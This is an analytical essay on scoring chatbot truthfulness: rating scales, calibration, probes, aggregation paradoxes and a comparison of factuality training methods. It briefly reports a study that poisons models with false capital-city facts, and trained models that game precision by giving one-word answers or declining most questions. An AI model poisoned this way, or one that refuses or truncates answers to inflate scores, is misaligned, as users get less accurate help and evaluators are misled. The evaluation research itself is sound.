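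The average free rating hardly changed across PolitiFact's three lowest levels, pants on fire, false and mostly false (the newer name for barely true). It rose steeply around half true and levelled off between mostly true and true. Mizzaro suggests that the codes should perhaps be 0, 0.5, 1.8, 3.1, 4.5 and 5 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Under the even codes, the earlier source with two half-true claims and its rival with one true and one false claim both average 3. Under Mizzaro's codes, the source averages 3.1 and its rival 2.75.

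I wouldn't replace the evenly spaced codes with these values. If raters can't tell which statements PolitiFact calls "pants on fire" and which it calls "false", both groups will get the same average, however far apart the raters think those levels are. So the gaps between averages reflect raters' confusion as well as the distance they perceive between levels. The gaps also depend on the scale, since the averages from the six-level ratings didn't show the same curve. On the six-level scale, half-true statements were statistically indistinguishable from mostly false ones, while with free numbers they were indistinguishable from mostly true and true ones. This shift matters because the position of "half true" decides which source scores higher.

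### Seven ratings instead of one

Raters may also disagree because they have different faults in mind. A politician who quotes one favourable statistic may be correct and precise but leave out most of the relevant facts. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, therefore asked for eight ratings of each of the 180 statements from 2020, one for overall truthfulness and seven for separate qualities. Each rating used a five-point scale from "completely disagree" (−2) to "completely agree" (+2).

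Of the seven, correctness was closest to overall truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average ratings on the PolitiFact statements. For the other six, the table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two ratings put the statements in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Quality | PolitiFact statements | ABC statements |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's trustworthiness | 0.60 | 0.56 |
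| Completeness | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Informativeness | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Neutrality | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Precision | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Soprano and colleagues conclude that each quality measures a different aspect of truthfulness. That may be right, but the weak correlations between the qualities are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Alpha for the individual qualities was only 0.02 to 0.08, which suggests the ratings were noisy, and two noisy ratings will correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing.

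If the qualities are distinct, a single truthfulness rating already combines them, using weights that each rater chooses privately. When one claim is more precise and another more complete, neither ranks higher until someone sets the weights. The top row poses a different problem because the speaker's trustworthiness isn't a quality of the claim. Raters may have judged the claims by who made them, or trustworthy politicians may make truer claims. A company that pays people to rate chatbots' claims would be wise to hide which chatbot made each one.

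### Scores from a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of a claim's tokens gives the claim's likelihood, which some researchers use as a sign of truth. It is only a rough sign because long sentences and rare names lower the likelihood, so a true claim about an obscure village may score below a popular misconception. Two common variants are the negative log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum, and perplexity, which also corrects for length. Lower values of either mean the model finds the text more probable.

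Another method, usually written P(True), is to ask the model whether a claim is true and use the probability that the next token is "True" as the score. Some versions divide this by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which can change the order of the claims. Suppose "True" gets 0.30 and "False" gets 0.10 for one claim, and each gets 0.40 for another. The second claim has the higher raw score, 0.40 against 0.30, but after the division the first is higher, at 0.75 against 0.50.

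*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library with over 30 methods for scoring a model's answers. Some methods produce scores between 0 and 1, while others produce scores that run from 0 down without limit. A score of −12 on one method is not directly comparable with 0.7 on another, so researchers usually rely on a measure that uses only the order of the scores.

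AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. If three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true claim scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. Squaring all six scores, or changing them in any other way that keeps their order, leaves AUROC at 0.89. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a claim scored 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of being true, or that the step from 0.3 to 0.4 equals the step from 0.8 to 0.9.

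Calibration tests the numerical values of the scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the claims that get about 0.7 are true. A common summary, the expected calibration error, groups claims into ten bands by score. It is the average gap between a band's mean score and its share of true claims, weighted by the number of claims in each band.

A score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. In a set where half the claims are true, giving every claim 0.5 produces a calibration error of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Giving every true claim 0.2 and every false one 0.1 produces a perfect AUROC of 1 but a calibration error of 0.45.

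In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. The table shows some of the scores, averaged across the languages.

| Score | AUROC (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.567 | 0.129 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| Perplexity | 0.644 | 0.477 |
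| P(True) | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| P(True), divided as above | 0.694 | 0.206 |
| Contrastive score | 0.689 | 0.115 |

Negative log-likelihood and perplexity score the same on ordering but very differently on calibration. Neither is confined to values between 0 and 1, so the researchers rescaled each to put its lowest and highest values at the ends of that range. Perplexity grows exponentially with negative log-likelihood, so a few very improbable statements probably took up most of its range and left the rest close together. The choice of rescaling therefore strongly affected numbers that a reader might take for probabilities.

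The paper's proposed contrastive score can more plausibly be read as the probability that a claim is true. It compares the claim's likelihood after a text that describes factual statements with its likelihood after a text that describes false ones. If the claim is twice as likely after the first text, and true and false claims are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the claim has a two-thirds probability of being true. Rare names lower both likelihoods, so their effect largely cancels out. The researchers also adjust for length, so the score only approximates this probability.

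A score can have a low calibration error and still be poor at separating true claims from false ones. The contrastive score had a lower calibration error in Hindi (0.060) than in English (0.158), but its AUROC was also lower in Hindi (0.581) than in English (0.778). This can happen when a score stays close to the overall share of true claims, which keeps its calibration error low even if it barely separates true claims from false ones.

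The library that Yaldiz and colleagues describe offers two ways to convert scores to a scale from 0 to 1. One is the stretching that Srey and colleagues used, which adds nothing to the order. The other is isotonic regression, which uses claims whose truth is already known. If 70 of 100 such claims with scores near −12 were true, −12 becomes 0.7. The result is a probability, provided that new claims resemble the old ones. A score calibrated on trivia questions may be very inaccurate for medical advice. Calibration also doesn't make the score a measure of how close a claim is to the truth.

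One can also ask the model for a number. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this method and P(True) on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and got the following AUROCs.

| Task | Stated confidence | P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.836 | 0.772 |
| School mathematics | 0.652 | 0.833 |
| Claims in biographies | 0.717 | 0.658 |

Neither method orders answers better on every task. SAFE's automated searches supplied the true and false labels for the biographies, so their row measures agreement with another program. An AI judge's grade from 1 to 10 is also a stated number and needs the same two tests. If claims graded 7 are true 90 per cent of the time and claims graded 8 are true 92 per cent of the time, a company can replace the grades with those percentages and average them. It can't do this if it knows only the AUROC.

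### Probes and claims that are neither true nor false

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program used to estimate from these activations whether a statement is true. A simple probe averages the activations for many true statements, does the same for many false ones, and takes the line from one average to the other as the "truth direction". A new statement's score is how far along this direction its activations lie, measured from a boundary between the two groups.

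*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) warns against treating this distance as a degree of belief. Researchers often pass it through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a distance of 1 becomes 0.73. But the unit of distance is arbitrary. Doubling every distance would change that 0.73 to 0.88 without changing any verdict or ranking. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the model may be uncertain about the claim or the probe may be unable to tell true from false in that part of the model.

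They also object that a single line has no place for statements the model has no information about. To test this, they wrote statements about invented cities, medicines and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They mixed these with true and false statements and ran several probes on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently labelled the invented ones true or false, even though the researchers had let them return "neither".

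Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe looks for three separate signals, for true, false and neither. It did better and carried over better to topics outside its training. The directions for "true" and "false" were nearly independent, averaging 1.93 on a measure that would be 1 for a single line and 2 for two fully independent directions. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the two directions would point exactly opposite ways. Pushing a model's activations along the "true" direction also made it favour correct words over random ones, which suggests that the direction plays some part in what the model writes. However, one of the simpler probes had nearly as strong an effect, despite classifying less reliably.

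"Neither" here describes what a model has learned, not borderline cases of "tall". Many people would call the statement about Staakess false, since there is no such city. But the result matters for anyone who wants one number per claim, because the ranking can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose a probe gives one claim 0.40 for true, 0.10 for false and 0.50 for neither, and gives another 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The second claim ranks higher on its "true" score alone, but the first ranks higher if the "false" score is subtracted. Both rankings are reasonable, and the probe's output gives no reason to prefer one. The experiments cover only short statements that relate two things, so longer claims may behave differently.

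### False statements from models that score the truth higher

All these model-derived scores are supposed to indicate something about what a model will assert. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found cases where even the order of the scores does not. They trained three models on false statements about the capitals of 12 countries, with 128 statements for each country. They then scored the true and the false capital as answers to a question and compared the scores with what the model wrote when asked that question.

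Llama, the worst of the three, stated a false capital 17 times, and in 10 of those cases it gave the true capital a higher score. This happened five times with Gemma and once with Qwen. No model stated the true capital while scoring the false one higher. The models were small and the researchers trained each only once this way, so the frequencies may not hold for other systems.

Differences in how names are split into tokens can produce such a mismatch. Each name's score was the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. In an invented example, the true capital has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.99, which gives a score of about 0.44. The false one has a single token with a probability of 0.4. The true capital scores higher, but a model that always writes the most probable next token starts with the false one, since 0.4 is more than 0.2. Someone grading the truthfulness of a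 chatbot's output should therefore grade what it wrote rather than rely on scores for answers it might have given.

A related experiment shows the value and limits of using differences between scores. Tian and Rizoiu trained a very small Qwen model on 500 false statements per country. For some countries, the true capital still scored higher afterwards, so someone checking only the order would have found nothing wrong. But its average lead had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale. Per token, the true capital had been about 98 million times as probable as the false one, and was now only about 1.16 times as probable.

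The size of the lead was much less useful for predicting mistakes. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked a country's capital from the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Tian and Rizoiu ranked countries by how well the false capital scored against the true one, then compared that ranking with how many picks training had shifted to the false capital. The rank correlation ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across models, amounts of training and runs. Each correlation is based on only 11 countries, so some of the spread is chance, but the results give no reason to treat a lead of 4 as twice as safe as a lead of 2.

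## When a comparison depends on the rule that combines the scores

Scores that only rank claims can still settle some comparisons between whole answers. Suppose chatbots A and B each make three claims. A fact-checker rates A's claims half-true, mostly true and true, and B's claims false, mostly true and mostly true. A's worst claim is truer than B's worst, their middle claims tie, and A's best is truer than B's best. A therefore gets the higher total under any scoring that gives truer labels higher numbers.

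### Comparisons that come out the same under many rules

The general test is to sort both lists from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. If A's claim is at least as true as B's at every rank, A scores at least as high as B under any rule that gives truer claims higher scores and adds them up, because each number in A's sum is at least as large as the matching number in B's. This covers the plain average, every code for "half-true" and every positive severity exponent. The median and the worst claim can't favour B either.

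Counting the claims gives the same result as sorting them. A passes the test if, for every level, it has at least as many claims at or above that level as B does. Here A has one true claim and B has none, both have two claims that are at least mostly true, and A has three that are at least half-true while B has two. If B had more claims than A at or above any level, a fact-checker could put B ahead by scoring everything from that level up close to 1 and everything below it close to 0. When each chatbot has more claims than the other at or above some level, the order of the claims doesn't determine which one scores higher.

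The test can work even if some claims can't be ranked against each other. Suppose A says that Bob is tall and the coat is red, while B says that Alan is tall and the coat is red. If Bob is taller than Alan, we can pair the two claims about height and the two about the coat, and A's claim is at least as true as B's in both pairs. This doesn't require deciding whether "the coat is red" is truer than "Alan is tall".

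When verdicts are yes-or-no and two answers have the same number of claims, the one with more supported claims always passes the test. This is why precision and F1@K could disagree earlier only about answers of different lengths. But the test treats all claims alike, so its result may not hold when claims are weighted by importance. If A's half-true claim is about a drug dose and B's false one is about someone's middle name, a grader who uses such weights may prefer B.

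Graders who agree that severe falsehoods should be penalized more than in proportion to their size can rank more pairs of answers without choosing an exact rule. For each answer, they list the shortfalls (1 minus the accuracy score) from largest to smallest and keep a running total. If G's running total is never higher than H's, G's penalty is no higher than H's under every rule whose penalty rises with the shortfall at a steady or increasing rate. These rules include every severity exponent of 1 or more.

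| | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy scores | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 1 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Two largest together | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All three together | 0.8 | 0.9 |

G has the better worst claim but H has the better middle one, so comparing them rank by rank doesn't show which is better overall. Comparing their running totals shows that G is better.

To see why, suppose a grader penalizes only the part of each claim's shortfall above some threshold c. If k of G's claims have shortfalls above c, G's total penalty is the sum of its k largest shortfalls minus k × c. H's k largest shortfalls add up to at least as much, so H's penalty is at least as large as G's. This holds at every threshold, and any penalty that starts at zero and rises at a steady or increasing rate can be built by adding up penalties of this kind.

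A grader who fails every claim below 0.7 would still prefer H, because H has one failure and G has two. This penalty jumps at 0.7, and below that a claim at 0.2 gets the same penalty as one at 0.6. The running totals also depend on the sizes of the scores as well as their order, because they add shortfalls together. Squaring all the accuracy scores keeps the claims in order, but the two largest shortfalls then add up to 1.28 for G and 1.15 for H, so G no longer passes.

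### A case where the exponent decides

Suppose answer E has accuracy scores of 1, 1 and 0.2, and answer F has three scores of 0.7. F's worst claim scores higher than E's, but E's other two claims score higher than F's. Adding up the shortfalls from 1, starting with the worst claim, gives running totals of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for E and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for F, so the totals don't show which answer is better either. The penalty is 0.8^a for E and 3 × 0.3^a for F, where a is the severity exponent.

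| Exponent | Penalty for E | Penalty for F | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | E |
| 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.78 | about level |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.27 | F |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.02 | F |

An exponent of 1 amounts to comparing the means, which are 0.73 for E and 0.70 for F, so E ranks ahead. The penalties are equal when (0.8 / 0.3)^a = 3, which gives a = ln 3 / ln(8/3), or about 1.12. Any larger exponent puts F ahead. Two graders who want exponents of 2 and 4 therefore agree on the ranking of this pair, but both disagree with a grader who takes a plain average.

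E's lead on the mean is also fragile. F would lead on the mean too if its three scores were 0.74 instead of 0.70, and the crowd ratings described earlier are far too imprecise to distinguish those scores. A company publishing the comparison could report that E leads only for exponents below about 1.12, which is more useful to readers than two totals calculated with an exponent the company picked.

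### Answers of different lengths

The choice between totals and averages matters when answers contain different numbers of claims, as they usually do. Suppose a short answer makes 10 claims that each score 0.9 for accuracy, and a long one makes 20 claims that each score 0.5. The long answer has the higher total, 10 to 9, but the lower average.

| Rule | Short answer | Long answer | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
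| Mean accuracy | 0.9 | 0.5 | short |
| Total accuracy | 9 | 10 | long |
| Total shortfall (lower is better) | 1 | 10 | short |
| Total accuracy, after subtracting 0.2 per claim | 7 | 6 | short |

Total accuracy and total shortfall rank the two answers differently, even though they use the same scores. A chatbot can raise its total accuracy by adding any claim that isn't completely false, and it can minimize its total shortfall by saying nothing. The last row shows that comparing totals also depends on where the scale's zero is. Subtracting 0.2 from each score takes 2 points from the short answer and 4 from the long one. On an interval scale the zero is arbitrary, so comparing total accuracy is meaningful only if both answers have the same number of claims. Comparing means is meaningful even when the numbers differ, because the subtraction lowers both means by 0.2.

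The rank-by-rank test still works for means. Copying each claim in the short answer once gives both answers 20 claims without changing the short answer's mean. The short answer then has 0.9 at every rank and the other answer has 0.5, so the short answer has the higher mean under every increasing scoring of the claims.

Totals have a worse problem than an arbitrary zero, because enough barely accurate beliefs could outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Talbot discusses this problem in *Repugnant Accuracy*. It is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If we judge populations by their total happiness, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Talbot argues that the only plausible way to avoid the problem for beliefs is to hold that accuracy about certain propositions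 has no value, or almost none.

That is similar to the filter for chatbots that gives obvious claims almost no weight. The filter doesn't help when the mediocre claims are all about something important, such as twenty half-reliable statements about a patient's medicines, because accuracy there clearly matters.

Averages, by contrast, can penalize an answer for adding a useful claim. Adding an eleventh claim with an accuracy of 0.85 to the short answer lowers its mean from 0.9 to about 0.895, even if the claim is exactly what the user needed. Each claim also counts for less as an answer grows longer. Pruss (2025) takes this effect to its limit to argue against averaging the accuracy of people's beliefs. If there are infinitely many people, one person's accuracy makes no difference to the average, so by that measure it doesn't matter what she believes.

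A compromise is to keep totals but choose the zero for a reason. The scheme by Kalai and colleagues, with its confidence threshold t, does this. The expected score for a claim with probability p of being true simplifies to

(p − t) / (1 − t)

so the expected total is the sum of the probabilities after moving the zero to t, apart from a constant factor. The zero is now the probability below which a user would rather hear nothing. If the scores in the example are probabilities, the short answer is ahead for every t above 0.1. Few people want to hear claims that are 90 per cent likely to be false, so nearly all users should prefer the short answer, and they needn't agree on t.

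### Judges and qualities without a common scale

So far, each claim or answer has had one score on one scale. A company may instead use several judges, or rate correctness and completeness separately. It then has to combine rankings of the same systems that may have nothing else in common.

Majority voting, an obvious way to combine scores, can produce a cycle in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three models ranked as follows for accuracy, speed and brevity.

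| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model beats one of the others on two of the three measures, so majority rule gives no overall winner. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

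Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles but makes the order of two models depend on which others are included. In the test on world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked ahead of GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Gordienko and colleagues then added a sixteenth, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it moved Claude-3-Opus down a place for speed without affecting GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 came out ahead overall. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

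These aren't just faults of two badly chosen rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options to rank and at least two voters, no voting rule meets all of a short list of reasonable conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply his theorem to words such as "healthy", with the different respects in which someone can be healthy as the voters. With judges as the voters and chatbots as the options, the conditions are:

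- The rule uses only the order in which each judge puts the chatbots.
- It works for every combination of orders.
- It produces a complete ranking without circles.
- If every judge puts one chatbot above another, so does the rule.
- Its ranking of two chatbots depends only on how the judges rank those two.
- No single judge always gets their way.

Majority voting breaks the condition about circles, and averaging places breaks the one about ranking two chatbots without regard to the others.

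Judges' rankings usually follow a pattern that can prevent this problem. Suppose the chatbots can be lined up from terse to talkative, and each judge has a favourite somewhere on the line and likes the others less the further they are from it. If the number of judges is odd and none of them has ties, majority voting can't produce a circle. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures and found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of them, or about 41 per cent. A benchmark's designers can run the same check before they rely on majority voting.

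Another way around Arrow's theorem is to ask the judges for more than a ranking. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's other conditions can all hold if differences in score mean the same thing for every judge, even when each judge has a different zero. A weighted sum of the scores then satisfies them. Suppose judge 1 gives chatbot P 60 points and chatbot Q 50, while judge 2 gives them 70 and 75. P leads by 130 to 125. If judge 2 were more generous and gave both chatbots 20 more points, P would still lead by 5. But if judge 2 used a scale three times as wide, giving 210 and 225 points for the same opinions, Q would lead by 275 to 270. A judge who spreads the scores out therefore gets extra influence, but a generous judge doesn't change the ranking as long as every judge grades every chatbot.

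Multiplying the scores together avoids this problem for measures on ratio scales, such as length or weight. Each score can first be raised to a power that reflects its importance. Changing a unit then multiplies every option's result by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

Both the weighted sum and the product require a choice of weights. Suppose chatbot P scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for completeness, while Q scores 0.7 and 0.8. In a weighted sum that gives correctness weight w and completeness 1 − w, P is ahead only when w is above 0.6. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that ordinary language often allows many combining rules, which makes comparisons such as "healthier than" vague. They count a comparison as definitely true if it holds under every rule that the context allows. If the allowed weights for correctness run from 0.7 to 0.9, P is definitely better, but if they run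 from 0.5 to 0.7, there is no definite answer.

One could avoid weights by calling P better than Q only if it does at least as well on every quality and better on at least one. This rule is safe but leaves most pairs unranked, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden find so many unranked pairs implausible for everyday words. On a published leaderboard, the rule would at least separate the leads that depend on weights from those that don't.

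Measures on different types of scale are even harder to combine. A grader might measure a chatbot's errors about train times in minutes, which is a ratio scale, and rate its completeness as poor, fair or good, which is an ordinal scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. It assumes that nobody can compare minutes with completeness directly, and adds conditions much like Arrow's, including one that tiny changes in a score shouldn't have drastic effects. Under these assumptions, one type of measure settles the whole ranking and the other doesn't even break ties. Dropping the condition about tiny changes would allow completeness to break ties, but a difference of one second would still outweigh any difference in completeness.

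Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem treats a change of units like a change in the facts. Suppose P is off by 2 minutes on average and has good completeness, while Q is off by 1 minute and has only fair completeness. A traveller may prefer P. If the errors are converted to seconds, they become 120 and 60, and she should still prefer P. But if P's errors really grew to 120 minutes and Q's to 60, she could sensibly switch to Q. The theorem requires the same ranking in both cases because the numbers are the same, and Hedden and Nebel see no good reason to accept that.

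Their reply seems right, so the theorem doesn't rule out a sensible overall ranking. They say they aren't proposing any particular rule, so the grader still has to decide how many minutes of error an improvement from fair to good completeness is worth. The theorem also doesn't cover absolute scales such as factual precision, so it doesn't apply directly to a benchmark that reports only shares of supported claims.

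### How often rankings change in practice

The combining rule doesn't always matter. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026) compared several ways of combining scores for models that turn text into numbers representing its meaning. On the task of matching sentences with their translations, the rules' rankings had an average agreement of 0.992, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is likely because a model that matches sentences well in one dataset usually does so in others, so changing the rule hardly changes the ranking. Accuracy, speed and brevity conflict much more, so the choice of rule is more likely to affect a ranking that combines them.

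*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tests truthfulness more directly. It examines five published methods of training language models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original papers had used different models, tests and measures, so their results were not comparable. The researchers first tried to reproduce each paper's results in its own setting, and none reproduced in full. They then applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with those of the unmodified model.

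The researchers used four tests. VeriScore graded answers to 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual requests, and GPT-4o graded short answers to 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA. No method did significantly better than the base model on any test, except in two results on biographies after the researchers had filtered out irrelevant claims. FactGRPO gained 0.017 on F1@20. FAITH gained on precision, but it had learned to answer almost everything in about one word, and its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims.

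#### What to do with empty answers

FAITH's score depends heavily on the rule for answers with no checkable claims. Most of its answers to the 253 factual requests contained no claim that VeriScore could check. Counting those answers as 0 gives FAITH a precision of 0.101, far below the base model's 0.618, while leaving them out gives 0.781. FAITH's two figures imply that only about one in eight of its answers contained a checkable claim. The base model made about 29 claims per answer, so leaving out its empty answers would presumably change its score very little, and FAITH would move from last place to first.

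A similar effect occurs on the short questions when a model declines to answer. The table gives SimpleQA results for the base model and three of the methods.

| Model | Declined | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 81.2% | 3.4% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 85.1% | 3.2% | 21.5% |
| FactGRPO | 41.4% | 5.2% | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 0.0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME ranks last of the four on all questions and first on those attempted. The contrast was even starker when the researchers tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.71 per cent, compared with 2.00 per cent for the model it was built from, an improvement close to the published one. But it declined 93 per cent of the questions, up from about 10 per cent, and got two right, down from nine.

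#### Evidence, recall and the judge

The researchers also rescored the answers, changing one part of the grading at a time. They conclude that the source of evidence, the value of K and the judge each change the results more than any training method does.

Changing the evidence had the largest effect on rankings. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers. The base model's score dropped from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the base model with web search but above it with Wikipedia, FactGRPO significantly so.

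Changing K altered the scores a lot but hardly affected the models' order. In an earlier round of scoring, the base model's F1@K for biographies fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29, and FactGRPO's fell from 0.464 to 0.347. All six models kept the same order at the five values of K the researchers tried, with FactGRPO first, the base model second and FAITH last. On the other factual requests, only FactAlign and KnowRL, which were almost level, changed places. Someone comparing F1@K scores from two papers that used different values of K could therefore mistake the effect of K for an improvement five times the size of FactGRPO's lead. This is much less of a concern when comparing models within one paper.

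Statistical significance was less stable than the order. Adding one more trained model to the pool raised the median number of claims per biography from 20 to 23. With K set to 23, FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 was no longer significant, although none of its answers had changed.

Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA.

| Model | Accuracy, judged by GPT-4o | Accuracy, judged by gpt-oss-120b |
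|---|---|---|
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| Base model | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

Switching to the new judge raised the base model's score by 5 points, more than any method raised it under either judge. FactAlign and FLAME swapped first and second place, but their scores were so close to each other and to the base model's that the swap means little. FactGRPO and FAITH scored far below the others under both judges.

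The researchers' conclusion therefore holds for improvements but not for losses. With GPT-4o as the judge, FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost about 25, several times the effect of changing judges. A gap that large can persist when the judge changes, but a lead of one or two points may disappear on a second run of the same software. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

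Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 per cent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 per cent of its rejections. VeriScore therefore probably underestimates precision, and a method that produces many true claims with little evidence online may be better than its score. But the two researchers agreed on only 78 per cent of the claims, so human checking wouldn't give a fixed standard either.

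The study is weaker evidence about training methods than about grading. The researchers trained each method only once and used less training than some of the original papers. FactGRPO, for example, got 400 training steps instead of about 3,700, so a full-length run might have produced a real improvement. These limits don't affect the experiments that varied the evidence, K and the judge, because the researchers graded the same answers each time.
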